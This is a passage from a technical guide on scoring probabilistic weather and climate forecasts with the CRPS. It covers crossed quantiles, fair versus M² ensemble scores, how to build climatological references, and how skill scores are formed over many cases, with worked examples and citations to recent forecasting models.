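The threshold of 30 applies to levels scattered at random. Five quantiles deliberately reported at midpoint levels give a smaller error, averaging 2.5% in the normal case.

### Crossed quantiles

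Zamo and Naveau assume that the values are in increasing order. Crossed quantiles, such as 17 °C at level 0.3 and 15 °C at level 0.5 in the earlier example, violate this assumption. No distribution can have such quantiles, because cumulative probability cannot fall as temperature rises.

A crossing adds the same amount to the score whatever the observation. Exchanging the two values leaves the sum of the absolute errors unchanged and alters only the terms (2t − 1)(y − q), and y cancels from the change. If the value at the lower level exceeds the value at the higher level by g, and the levels differ by Δt, the crossing adds 2 × Δt × g/M to the score. In the example this is 2 × 0.2 × 2/5 = 0.16 °C, the difference between the pinball score of 2.12 and the correct 1.96.

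Sorting the quantiles removes the extra loss from crossing, and interpolation needs a sorted list anyway. The error-minus-spread formula gives the sorted score whatever order the values are in, so it hides crossing. At midpoint levels, twice the mean pinball loss of the unsorted quantiles minus this score measures how badly they cross. This difference is worth reporting if users receive the quantiles unsorted.

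With unequal weights, sorting can raise the weighted pinball sum, because a value may move to a level with more weight. Sorting is still right when scoring a distribution. For a weighted interval score, whether to sort should depend on the rules of the competition or forecast hub.

### The forecast as issued or the system's potential

For random draws, both divisors are valid, but they measure different things. The M² score measures the quality of the list that users received, which is what a flood warning centre needs to know if it must act on 10 members. The fair score estimates how the forecasting system would do with unlimited members, so a developer needs it when deciding whether a new model deserves a larger ensemble.

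Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) kept the M² version in *GenCast* for a further reason. GenCast, a machine-learning weather model from Google DeepMind, starts its members from a finite set of estimates of the current weather. The team could generate more forecasts with little computation, but only by reusing those starting points. The fair score would therefore have been misleading, because it estimates the score of an infinite ensemble of independent members, which the system could not provide. The choice matters little to their main comparison, because GenCast and ECMWF's ensemble both had 50 members, so the M² version raised both scores by about 2%.

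*WeatherNext 3* (2026) gives a similar justification. Its ensemble combines copies of a model trained from different random seeds, so its members are not independent draws from a single distribution. The M² score also reflects the forecast users would receive. The paper makes an exception for ECMWF's ensemble where the full set of members was unavailable, and notes that the two versions of the score differ little at around 50 members.

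FourCastNet 3 uses the fair score for all results with 50-member ensembles, following the conventions of the WeatherBench 2 benchmark. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues, 2026) uses it with 56 members because its average does not depend on ensemble size. The formula printed in that paper has no factor of ½ on the pairwise sum, so anyone who copies it and counts each pair in both orders will subtract twice the spread term, which rewards ever wider forecasts.

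*Sonny-ENS* (2026) reports the fair score for 51 members, 17 from each of three models. A similar arrangement led the WeatherNext 3 team to avoid the fair score, but their objection seems minor here. Each member is paired with 50 others, of which 16, or 32%, come from the same model. Independent draws from the three models pooled would give 33.3%. The spread term is therefore slightly too large, but the effect is tiny unless the models disagree strongly.

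Ensemble size varies much more in climate modelling, where each extra simulation takes a lot of computing time. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a benchmark for climate models, uses the fair score to avoid penalising small ensembles for their size. The fair score needs at least two members, because it divides by M(M − 1), which is zero for a single simulation. The benchmark asks for about ten, because good and bad models are hard to tell apart with small ensembles.

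When two forecasts have the same number of members, the choice often hardly affects the comparison. *Generative Atmospheric Super-Resolution from Heterogeneous In Situ Observations through Composable Interfaces* (2026) tests whether extra observations improve a model that reconstructs detailed weather fields. Over the contiguous United States, the extra observations lowered the M² score by 9.98% on average. Switching to the fair score changed the average improvements by at most 0.10 percentage points and did not change the ranking.

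The main danger is mixing quantiles with random draws. *Improving sub-seasonal wind-speed forecasts in Europe with a non-linear model* (2024) compares a statistical method that generates 200 members with 10-member ECMWF forecasts. The paper does not use the fair score because the 200 members are not independent. Instead, it reduces them to 10 quantiles to match the ECMWF ensemble size and scores both lists with the discrete formula.

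A list of quantiles and a list of random draws are not directly comparable, even when they have the same length. For two equally good, calibrated normal forecasts, 10 midpoint quantiles have an expected M² score of 0.568 and 10 random draws 0.621, so the quantiles would appear 8.5% better. Scoring the 10 ECMWF members with the fair formula and the quantiles with M² would make both scores estimate the CRPS of the full distribution.

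### When the members depend on each other

The fair score is exact only if the members are independent draws, given the weather at the start of the forecast. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, shows how post-processing, the statistical correction of a model's output, can violate this condition. Many methods adjust each member using the ensemble mean, which makes every corrected member depend on all the others.

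Roberts first worked out a case in which the raw forecasts were already perfect, so no correction could improve them. A simple linear adjustment, tuned to minimise the fair score, nevertheless appeared to help:

| Members used for tuning | Fair score before | Fair score after | Spread-error ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.564 | 0.446 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 0.564 | 0.556 | 1.24 |
| 50 | 0.564 | 0.564 | 1.04 |

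With three members the score fell by 21%, but the adjustment made the spread about two and a half times as large as it should have been. Tuning on the M² score kept the spread at the correct size, but the corrected members varied too little from one forecast to the next. With 10 members they had only 90% of the observations' total variance.

Quantiles are an extreme case of the same dependence, because each one has a fixed place relative to the others. This dependence makes the fair score of five midpoint quantiles 19% too low, just as it makes coupled members look better than they are.

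Roberts found the effect in practice with a neural network that shares information between ensemble members while correcting ECMWF's forecasts of weekly mean temperature. When trained on the fair score with nine members, the network produced forecasts whose spread was about 20% larger than their error. Training with three members was unstable and gave a spread-to-error ratio of 2.8.

In the nine-member evaluation, the corrected forecasts of departures from the seasonal norm in weeks 2 to 6 were clearly better than the uncorrected ones. With 100 members, the gain vanished and the corrected forecasts seemed worse. The size of the loss is uncertain because the 100-member test covered only 24 start dates, against 288 for the nine-member one, but a real improvement should not disappear when the ensemble grows.

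An alternative network that processed each member separately gave nearly the same results whether Roberts trained it with three or nine members and tested it with nine or 100. Most of its benefit came from removing systematic bias, and in week 1 it made forecasts of departures from the norm slightly worse. Anyone who reports a fair score for post-processed ensembles should therefore also check the spread-error ratio and, where possible, repeat the evaluation with a larger ensemble.

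### Daily quantiles are not trajectories

Choosing the right divisor is enough to score one quantity at one time, but it does not ensure that the values make sense as a sequence over several days. An ensemble member is a complete trajectory, meaning one possible course of events. A daily quantile describes only one day, so joining the 0.1 quantiles of successive days does not produce such a trajectory.

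Suppose an ensemble has two members that forecast a river's flow over two days. One has 100 m³/s on the first day and 0 on the second, and the other has the reverse, so both total 100. Sorting the values within each day produces one line with 0 on both days and another with 100 on both, for totals of 0 and 200. Sorting doesn't change the values on each day, so the daily scores stay the same. But if the observed flow is 100 and then 0, the original members score 0 for the total, while the sorted lines score 100 − 50 = 50.

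The hydrologists' guide from ECMWF shows this on a larger scale with an artificial ten-day forecast of 11 members. The members predict the same volume of water but different days for the peak. When the guide replaces them with 11 lines that join each day's quantiles, the lines wrongly suggest agreement about the timing and great uncertainty about the volume.

Both versions contain the same 11 numbers each day, and their daily scores range from 15 to 45 m³/s. For the total flow over the ten days, the real members score 127 m³/s and the quantile lines score 438 m³/s. For the variance of the flow within the period, the scores are 8.2 and 31.5. For both quantities, the guide first computes the value for each member and then applies the ordinary CRPS to the 11 results.

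A program that sorts members to compute a daily score should sort a copy to keep the trajectories intact. Daily quantiles alone do not determine the distribution of the ten-day total, so scoring that total requires the original members.

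## Building the climatological reference

A mean CRPS of 1.2 °C could be excellent in a place with changeable weather and poor where the temperature hardly varies. Forecasters therefore compare it with the mean CRPS of a reference forecast for the same cases, usually climatology. The skill score, CRPSS, is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's mean CRPS to the reference's, so a forecast that matches the reference's score gets 0 and a perfect forecast gets 1. Because the reference's score is the denominator, anything that makes it worse raises the reported skill of every forecast compared with it.

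### A full distribution at the same levels

The reference must be a full distribution. The CRPS of a calibrated normal distribution is 29% lower than that of its median alone, so a forecaster who issued the climatological distribution every day would get a skill of 0.29 against the long-term mean without any information about that day's weather.

Some archives supply only the mean for each date. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical method called EasyUQ to convert a seasonally varying climatology of single values into distributions. EasyUQ picks the distributions with the lowest mean CRPS on the evaluated data, under the constraint that a higher single value never leads to lower quantiles.

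The reference also needs the same formula, levels and weights as the forecast. Suppose a forecast is a calibrated normal distribution identical to climatology, so that its true skill is 0. If different methods score the two, the skill score is no longer 0:

| Forecast scored by | Reference scored by | Apparent skill |
|---|---|---|
| Nine deciles, plain average | Exact formula | −0.09 |
| Exact formula | Nine deciles, plain average | +0.09 |
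| The 23 levels of the COVID-19 hubs, equal weights | Exact formula | +0.11 |
| Five midpoint quantiles | Exact formula | −0.02 |
| Any method | The same method | 0 |

The −0.09 is 1 − 0.617/0.564, where 0.617 is the decile average and 0.564 is the exact score. When the forecast and the reference are both scored from deciles, both scores are 9.4% too high and the error cancels. The cancellation is exact only when the two distributions have the same shape, but it removes most of the error for most weather variables.

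### Choosing the past outcomes

The past outcomes should come from the same source as the observations that will verify the forecast. Many weather centres verify against an analysis, an estimate of the atmosphere's state that combines observations with a short model forecast, but take past outcomes from a reanalysis, the same kind of estimate made afterwards with one fixed model. Leutbecher warns that this can distort comparisons between centres. If every centre uses the same reanalysis for its climatology but verifies against its own analysis, the climatology scores worst for the centre whose analysis differs most from the reanalysis, which gives that centre's forecasts an easier reference to beat.

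According to Google Research's *FAQ* for WeatherBench 2, a benchmark for weather models, precipitation in these analyses reflects what is plausible for the underlying model more than what fell. A climatology built from these values is therefore a poor reference for forecasts verified against rain gauges.

More years of observations give a steadier estimate of the distribution, but the oldest may reflect a climate that no longer exists. If the reference is meant to be a forecast that someone could have issued at the time, all the years must precede the evaluation period.

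Using a window of days around the calendar date enlarges the sample. Thirty years contain only 30 values for 15 March, but a window of 15 days on each side contains 930, although neighbouring days resemble each other and the number of independent values is much smaller. The window also mixes part of the seasonal cycle into the distribution. In a town where the mean temperature follows a sine curve with an amplitude of 10 °C, and daily temperatures scatter around it with a standard deviation of 3 °C, a window of ±15 days raises the climatology's expected score by less than half a percent at the time of year when the mean changes fastest. A window of ±45 days, roughly a season, raises it by about 12%. A window of two to four weeks in total therefore has little effect on the score compared with one that spans a season.

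Each place and time of year needs its own climatological distribution, as does each hour of the day for variables with a daily cycle. For example, Leutbecher's training slides show separate maps of the climatological distribution of temperature for 15 March and 15 June.

The last step reduces the record to the forecast's levels. If the forecast consists of quantiles at levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the reference should too. The reduction itself can introduce a small mismatch, because software packages define sample quantiles differently. NumPy's default treats the smallest value as level 0 and the largest as level 1. For a record of 12, 15, 17, 19 and 24 °C it returns 13.2, 15.4, 17.0, 18.6 and 22.0 °C at the five midpoint levels, which is too narrow. The option "hazen" assigns the i-th of m sorted values to level (i − 0.5)/m, the midpoint convention, and returns the five original values.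 With the function `crps_levels` from the section on uneven levels, the reference score for one case is:

```python
def crps_climatology(record, t, y):
    q = np.quantile(record, t, method="hazen")
    return crps_levels(q, t, y)
```

The array `t` must be the one that scored the forecast.

### Outcomes from the evaluation period

The easiest record to obtain is the set of outcomes in the evaluation itself. Someone with n forecasts and n observations can pool the observations and score the pool as the forecast for every case. This reference is called in-sample climatology, and its mean CRPS has a simple form.

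Let T be the sum of all the cells in the pair table of the outcomes, and R_i the sum of the row for outcome y_i. When the whole list is the forecast and y_i the observation, the error term is R_i/n and the spread term is T/(2n²). The rows add up to T, so averaging over the n cases gives

Mean CRPS = T/n² − T/(2n²) = T/(2n²)

When climatology is built from the n outcomes being scored, its mean CRPS is half the mean absolute difference between those outcomes, with divisor n². It can be computed from the table of pairwise differences or from the sorted outcomes, without scoring each forecast. For outcomes of 12, 15, 17, 19 and 24 °C, the absolute differences over all ordered pairs sum to T = 112, so the mean CRPS is 112/50 = 2.24 °C. Gneiting and colleagues use this quantity as the reference for a skill score on weather data.

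The list contains the value it is supposed to predict, so nobody could have issued it in advance. Leaving out the evaluated case removes that advantage. Without y_i, the table loses one row and one column, and T falls by 2R_i. The score for y_i becomes

R_i/(n − 1) − (T − 2R_i)/(2(n − 1)²)

Averaged over all cases, this simplifies to T/(2(n − 1)²). Leaving out the evaluated case therefore multiplies the reference's score by exactly (n/(n − 1))², whatever the outcomes are. For the five temperatures, the score rises from 2.24 to 3.50 °C, and for n = 30 the factor is 1.07.

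Part of that 7% corrects the in-sample advantage, and the rest reflects the shorter record of 29 values. If the outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, the true climatology lies between the two versions:

| Number of outcomes n | In-sample score relative to the true climatology | Leave-one-out score relative to the true climatology | Apparent skill of the true climatology, in-sample | Apparent skill of the true climatology, leave-one-out |
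|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.25 | −0.25 | +0.20 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.11 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 1.03 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.01 | −0.01 | +0.01 |

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, warn more generally that the fewer the cases, the more an in-sample climatology resembles the observations, which makes the forecasts' skill come out too low. They recommend a long independent record or, failing that, cross-validation, which separates the verification data from the data that define the climatology. Consecutive days are not independent, so leaving out a single day is seldom enough and leaving out the whole year is safer.

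### What a short record costs

Now take the climatology from m earlier years, one value per year, and treat them as independent draws from the same distribution as the outcomes. Let D be the mean absolute difference between two independent draws. With divisor m², the record has the same excess as any list of random draws, D/(2m), so

Expected CRPS of the record = D/2 × (1 + 1/m)

The true climatology scores D/2. The record is worse by the factor 1 + 1/m, which for 30 years is 3.3%. A forecast with no information beyond the true climatology then gets a skill of

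1 − 1/(1 + 1/m) = 1/(m + 1)

or 0.03 for 30 years and 0.09 for 10. Forecasts that barely beat climatology, such as those for several weeks ahead, can owe most of their reported skill to this effect.

Reducing the record to a few quantiles does not remove the penalty, because each quantile is still estimated from m values. For a normal distribution, the penalty with the five midpoint quantiles is also about 1/m, on top of the 2.5% for having only five levels.

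Scoring the record with the fair formula or multiplying its mean score by m/(m + 1) corrects the bias. Both methods assume that years are independent and the climate is unchanged. Whether to correct depends on the question. A user who would otherwise consult the 30-year record needs the uncorrected version, to see how much the forecast improves on that record, flaws included. A scientist asking whether the forecasts contain any information about the coming weather needs the corrected version.

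### Small ensembles against an exact climatology

The same arithmetic lowers the skill score when the forecast, rather than the reference, consists of random draws. An ensemble of M draws from the true climatology, scored with divisor M² against the exact distribution, has an average skill of −1/M. With 10 members the average is −0.10, although the forecasting system is exactly as good as climatology.

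Researchers first addressed this bias in the ranked probability score, the older version of the CRPS for ordered categories. Müller, Appenzeller and colleagues (2005), in *A Debiased Ranked Probability Skill Score to Evaluate Probabilistic Ensemble Forecasts*, tried two remedies. Replacing the squared difference with the absolute difference removed the bias, but the resulting score is not strictly proper. The other remedy keeps the square and computes the climatological probabilities from random samples of the same size as the ensemble, so that the forecast and the reference have the same sampling error.

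Müller and colleagues estimated the handicapped reference by repeated sampling. Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller (2007), in *The discrete Brier and ranked probability skill scores*, replaced the sampling with a formula for the amount to add to the reference's score. Tippett (2008), in *Comment on “The Discrete Brier and Ranked Probability Skill Scores”*, simplified the formula to 1/M times the reference's own score, where M is now the size of the forecast ensemble. For the CRPS, the corresponding reference is D/2 × (1 + 1/M).

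Tippett also proved that the remedy is exact for a reliable (calibrated) forecast. Having only M members multiplies such a forecast's expected score by 1 + 1/M, so the factor appears in both numerator and denominator and cancels. It does not cancel for an unreliable forecast, because the penalty for having only M members depends on the forecast's spread, and an overconfident ensemble has less spread than a reliable one.

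Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008) showed in *On the effect of ensemble size on the discrete and continuous ranked probability scores* that the excess for a finite ensemble of M members is E|X₁ − X₂|/(2M), where X₁ and X₂ are two different members, even if the members are not independent. They need only be exchangeable, meaning that relabelling them would not change their joint distribution. A user can therefore remove the excess with the fair score whether or not the forecast is calibrated.

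Tippett tested the reference handicap on simulated forecasts with three categories. The forecasts and observations were normal, and two correlations controlled them: r, between the forecast signal and the observation, and r_f, between the forecast signal and an individual member. If r_f exceeds r, the forecast is overconfident. For the CRPS the same setting needs no simulation, because the skill of an unlimited ensemble is

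1 − 2√(1 − r × r_f) + √(1 − r_f²)

and M members with divisor M² lose a further √(1 − r_f²)/M. With 10 members, Tippett's five cases give:

| Forecast | r | r_f | Skill with unlimited members | 10 members against exact climatology | 10 members against handicapped climatology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Slightly overconfident | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
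| Very overconfident | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.27 | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Slightly underconfident | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Very underconfident | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Tippett found the same pattern for the categorical score. The handicap is exact for the reliable forecast and close for the underconfident ones, but it overstates the skill of the very overconfident forecast by 0.07, more than the 0.04 error it was meant to correct. The fair score against the exact climatology reproduces the unlimited-member column in every row, so for the CRPS it is the better correction whenever the individual members are available. If the forecasts are roughly calibrated, the handicap is still useful for a single-member forecast, for which the fair score does not exist, and for scores published without their ensembles.

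A corrected average can still be very noisy. For a seasonal forecasting system with 40 members and 15 past years for testing, Müller and colleagues found statistically significant skill only when the predictable signal exceeded about 0.3 times the unpredictable noise.

### One distribution for different places or seasons

A reference that ignores known differences between places raises the skill score of any forecast that accounts for them. Hamill and Juras illustrate this with an imaginary planet with two small islands and unpredictable weather. Daily maximum temperatures are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of +α on one island and −α on the other. The forecasts are random draws from each island's own climatology, so their skill should be 0.

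Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days per island and scored forecasts of whether the temperature would exceed 0. The three common measures they used, including the Brier skill score, were all near 0 when the islands had the same climate and rose steadily as α increased. With α = 1, the temperature exceeds 0 with probability 0.84 on one island and 0.16 on the other. Forecasting these probabilities gives an expected Brier score of 0.13, while the pooled reference forecasts 0.5 everywhere and scores 0.25, so the skill is 0.47.

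They did not test the CRPS, but the calculation is short because a climatology's expected CRPS is half the mean absolute difference between two independent outcomes drawn from it. Suppose temperatures at two stations are normally distributed with means of 0 °C and 20 °C and a standard deviation of 3 °C. Each station's own climatology has an expected CRPS of 3/√π = 1.69 °C. Two outcomes drawn from the pooled record come from the same station half the time and then differ by 3.39 °C on average. Otherwise they come from different stations and differ by 20 °C on average. The overall mean difference is 11.69 °C, so the pooled climatology has an expected CRPS of 5.85 °C, and each station's own climatology has an apparent skill of 1 − 1.69/5.85 = 0.71 against it.

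| Difference between station means (°C) | Score of the pooled climatology (°C) | Apparent skill of local climatology |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.69 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 2.22 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 3.35 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 5.85 | 0.71 |

Seasonal variation has the same effect. In the town with the sine-curve climate, a forecast that is just the climatology for the date has a skill of about 0.6 when the reference is a single year-round distribution.

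Pooling also makes differences between models harder to see. Suppose two models have skill scores of 0.10 and 0.30 against local climatology. Against the pooled reference for stations 20 °C apart, their scores are 0.74 and 0.80, so both models look excellent and nearly equal.

The effect is also large in real data. Hamill and Juras examined 25 winters of rain forecasts for the contiguous United States with the equitable threat score, a measure for yes-or-no forecasts. The score was about 0.415 when they calculated it over all grid points together. When they sorted the grid points into six classes by how often it rains more than 5 mm there, the weighted average of the class scores was about 0.28.

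A formula from a quite different field explains where the extra skill comes from. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DriveOddsBench*, test AI models that generate video of how a traffic scene might continue. They write the CRPSS of a model against climatology as

CRPSS = (I − D)/(U + I)

where U is the uncertainty that remains once the history of the scene is known, I is the information the history carries, and D is the model's distance from the true distribution (not the mean difference used above). Lumping unlike cases together increases I, since even trivial facts about a case then become informative. In the example of the two stations, the only history is the name of the station. U is 1.69, I is 4.15 and D is 0, which gives 0.71 again. Liu and colleagues define climatology separately for each of five families of traffic scenes, such as a vehicle ahead that is braking or one in the adjacent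 lane, so a model earns no credit for telling the families apart.

Gneiting and colleagues make a similar adjustment for weather. They call the year-round distribution a rather weak competitor and add the seasonally varying climatology as a more realistic one. Against this stronger reference, two AI models and ECMWF's physical model had skill for only about ten days ahead in forecasting temperature and wind near the ground.

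Dividing the data too finely leaves too little for each distribution and brings back the short-record penalty. With 30 years of daily data, a separate distribution for each station and date, using a window of a few weeks around the date, usually has enough data and still reflects differences between stations and seasons. The method of combining scores from many stations into one skill score also affects the result, even when every reference is sound.

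### A climate that has moved since the record

A reference for the right place and season can still be out of date. Suppose the climate has warmed by half a standard deviation (σ) since the record, with no change in spread. The old distribution now has an average CRPS of 0.634σ instead of 0.564σ. A forecast that only states the current climatology therefore has a skill of 1 − 0.564/0.634 = 0.11 against the old one. An offset between the source of the record and the source of the observations has the same effect.

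For small shifts, a shift of δ standard deviations raises the reference's score by a fraction of about δ²/2. A tenth of a standard deviation costs only 0.5%. What matters is therefore the size of the warming relative to the variability, and that differs greatly between daily and seasonal values. If the climate warms by 0.03 °C a year, this is 0.01 standard deviations a year for daily temperatures that scatter by 3 °C, but 0.05 for seasonal means that scatter by 0.6 °C. The next table shows how much worse than the current climatology a record of the most recent m years scores, with one value per year and divisor m²:

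| Years in the record | No trend | 0.01 standard deviations a year | 0.05 standard deviations a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10.2% | 14% |
| 20 | 5% | 5.6% | 18% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 4.5% | 32% |
| 50 | 2% | 5.2% | 72% |

For daily temperatures, 30 years is close to the best record length, but for seasonal means, a 30-year record is a very weak reference and even ten years may be too long.

Giving recent years more weight moves the centre of the record closer to the present but reduces its effective size. Weigel and colleagues introduced an effective ensemble size for combinations of models with unequal weights, and the same idea works for years. If year i has weight w_i and the weights add up to 1, the penalty 1/m becomes the sum of the squared weights. For a 30-year record, weights that rise linearly from 1 for the oldest year to 30 for the latest, before scaling to add up to 1, shift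 the centre about five years closer to the present but reduce the effective size to 23 years. Removing an estimated trend from the past values keeps all 30 years, but the trend estimate may be poor.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* compares two reference forecasts with a 24-member ensemble that predicted the mean summer temperature over Europe each spring from 1983 to 2009. With a constant warm bias removed, the ensemble had a mean CRPS of 0.138 K. The in-sample climatology of the 27 summers scored 0.215 K. Because the temperatures had a clear upward trend, Siegert also tried a persistence forecast, a normal distribution whose mean depends on the previous summer's temperature. It scored 0.179 K.

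The ensemble's skill is therefore 0.36 against climatology and 0.23 against persistence. The climatology's in-sample advantage lowers the ensemble's skill against it. Leaving out each summer in turn would multiply the climatology's score by (27/26)², to 0.232 K, and raise the skill to 0.40. Persistence also has an in-sample advantage, since Siegert fitted it to the same 27 summers. None of the three figures is precise with so few cases, but the choice of reference clearly matters more here than any refinement of the forecast's score. Siegert advises using whatever forecast would be easily available if the real one were not, including any trend or persistence that it could exploit.

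### A current definition and two checks

In Google Research's WeatherBench 2, the climatological ensemble has 30 members, one for each year from 1990 to 2019 in ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis. The commands published in WeatherBench 2's *Official Evaluation* produce results for 2020, so all 30 years come before the evaluation period. With divisor M², the limited number of members alone would make this reference score 3.3% worse than the true climatology. The fair score removes this difference on average.

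Google Research notes that a 30-year climatology includes some drift, especially for temperature, and that the benchmark does not correct for it. The middle of the record is 15.5 years before the middle of 2020, so warming of 0.03 °C a year would produce a shift of about 0.47 °C. This would add only about 0.01 to the skill score where daily temperatures scatter by 3 °C, but about 0.10 where they scatter by 1 °C, as they may over a tropical ocean. A map of skill against this reference could therefore show high values in some places simply because the weather there is steady and the climate has warmed.

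Hamill and Juras advise verifying that climatological forecasts show no skill, as expected, before evaluating anything else. In practice this takes two tests. The first passes the reference's own quantiles through the code that scores the forecasts. The skill must be exactly 0, and any other value suggests that the forecast and reference scores use different levels, weights or divisors. A weak reference also passes this test, so the second test scores a more specific climatology as if it were a forecast, for example one with a narrower window, a separate distribution for each station or a correction for the trend. If it beats the reference by more than the record lengths can explain, the reference is too weak, and the more specific climatology should replace it.

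## Forming the skill score over many cases

The CRPSS is one minus the ratio of the mean forecast score to the mean reference score, with each mean taken over all cases. Computing a ratio for each case and averaging the ratios gives a different number, and it rewards forecasters for overstating the probability of outcomes that climatology already predicts well.

### The gain as a share of the possible gain

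A skill score expresses a forecast's gain over the reference as a share of the gain a perfect forecast would make. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, writes it as

SS = (A_f − A_r)/(A_p − A_r)

where A_f is the average score of the forecast, A_r that of the reference and A_p that of a perfect forecast. The CRPS of a perfect forecast is 0, so the formula becomes

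CRPSS = 1 − A_f/A_r = 1 − Σ_k CRPS(F_k, y_k) / Σ_k CRPS(C_k, y_k)

where F_k is the forecast, C_k the reference and y_k the observation in case k, for k from 1 to n. Both averages divide by n, so the sums are enough. The units cancel as well, and the same forecasts get the same CRPSS in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If the mean score falls from 2.0 °C for climatology to 1.5 °C for the forecast, the CRPSS is 0.25.

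Some proper scores cannot be used to form a skill score this way. For a continuous outcome, the logarithmic score has no finite best value, because a density can be arbitrarily high at the value that occurs. Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, exclude it from their skill scores for a related reason. They require the expected score to be positive, and the expected logarithmic score can be negative.

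### Three days, two answers

Take climatological quantiles of 8, 12, 15, 18 and 22 °C at the five midpoint levels, the same on each of three days. Error minus spread gives these scores, in °C:

| Day | Forecast quantiles | Observation | Forecast score | Reference score | Skill on that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 15, 17, 19, 24 | 20 | 1.96 | 3.08 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 12, 13, 14, 15, 17 | 15 | 0.64 | 1.28 | 0.50 |
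| 3 | 19, 20, 21, 22, 24 | 16 | 4.24 | 1.48 | −1.86 |
| Mean | | | 2.28 | 1.95 | −0.33 |

The ratio of the means gives a CRPSS of 1 − 2.28/1.95 = −0.17. The mean of the three daily skill scores is −0.33, about twice as far below zero.

The two numbers differ only in how they weight the days. With r_k for the reference score on day k and s_k for the skill on that day,

CRPSS = Σ_k r_k s_k / Σ_k r_k

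so the ratio of means is itself an average of daily skill scores, in which a day counts in proportion to the reference's score. The plain mean counts every day equally. On day 3 climatology happened to do well, and the small denominator of 1.48 turned a forecast error of a few degrees into a skill of −1.86.

The choice can change the sign of the result. If the third forecast had been 1.24 °C cooler throughout, it would have scored 3.00, giving a CRPSS of +0.04 but a mean of the daily skill scores of −0.05.

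Both averages must cover the same cases, so a case without a forecast should be left out of the reference's average too. Gneiting and Raftery point out that scores for different sets of situations reflect both the forecaster's performance and how predictable the situations were. If the forecast for day 1 is missing, the CRPSS over the two remaining days is −0.77, but a program that still averages the reference's scores over all three days gives −0.25.

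### Why dividing case by case is improper

Suppose a forecaster thinks that 15 °C and 20 °C are the only possible temperatures tomorrow and are equally likely. If the forecaster states probability p for 15 °C, the CDF is p between 15 °C and 20 °C, so the CRPS is 5(1 − p)² if 15 °C occurs and 5p² if 20 °C occurs. An honest forecast has p = 0.5 and scores 1.25 °C in either case.

Now let the daily skill score be the target. The climatology above scores 1.28 if the outcome is 15 and 3.08 if it is 20, so the forecaster wants to minimise

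½ × 5(1 − p)²/1.28 + ½ × 5p²/3.08

The division acts like a change in the probabilities, because an error when 15 occurs counts 3.08/1.28 = 2.4 times as much as the same error when 20 occurs. The expected daily skill is therefore highest at p = 3.08/(1.28 + 3.08) = 0.71. Stating 71% for 15 raises the expected daily skill from 0.31 to 0.43 but worsens the expected CRPS from 1.25 to 1.46 °C.

Few forecasters deliberately hedge like this, but the same incentive affects anyone who selects or trains models on the mean of daily skill scores. The reference score is lowest near the middle of the climatological distribution and grows towards its edges. When the observation is 25 °C, this climatology scores 7.28 °C, so an extra degree of CRPS in the forecast lowers that day's skill score by less than a fifth as much as it would on a 15 °C day. Averaging daily skill scores therefore favours models that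 understate how unusual the weather will be.

Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are "generally improper", even when the score underneath is proper. The warning covers the ratio of means too, since the outcomes that determine the forecast's score also enter the denominator. But each outcome is then only one of n, and its influence fades. In the example, let the reference scores of the other n − 1 cases average 2.18 °C, midway between 1.28 and 3.08. The best probability to state for 15 is then 0.5 + 0.206/n:

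| Number of cases n | Best stated probability for 15 °C |
|---|---|
| 1 | 71% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 10 | 52% |
| 30 | 50.7% |
| 100 | 50.2% |

This agrees with Murphy (1973), who showed, as Gneiting and Raftery report, that for yes-or-no events the benefit of hedging against the Brier skill score becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Gneiting and Raftery add that similar arguments may hold for other proper scores, and they reject Mason's 2004 claim that the Brier skill score is fully proper.

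Pohle and colleagues avoid the problem by defining the skill score with expected scores instead of sample averages. The reference's expected score does not depend on what the forecaster states, so the skill score ranks forecasts exactly as the expected CRPS does. A skill score calculated from n cases is an estimate of this quantity, and the table shows how quickly the distortion in the estimate disappears as n grows.

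The per-case ratio is motivated by a real concern, which is that the cases with the most variable weather count most in an average CRPS. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) points out that this can lead to an unintuitive ranking of models, and develops a way to standardise proper scores that keeps them proper. A simpler method is to divide each case's score by a number fixed before the outcome, such as climatology's spread term, which is its expected score. For the three days it is 2.72 °C. Dividing by a constant doesn't change what a forecaster should state. The drawback is that the reference no longer has a skill of exactly 0 in a finite sample. Climatology averaged 1.95 °C over the three days, so its skill against its own expected score would be 0.28.

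### What recent papers calculate

Most papers that give a formula for the skill score divide one mean score by another. Baran and Lakatos (2025), in *Statistical post-processing of operational dual-resolution wind-speed ensemble forecasts*, average each score over the verification data and then take the ratio. Liu and colleagues do the same over recorded traffic scenes when they compare video models with climatology. Nine of their eleven models had a positive CRPSS, and the best reached 0.56.

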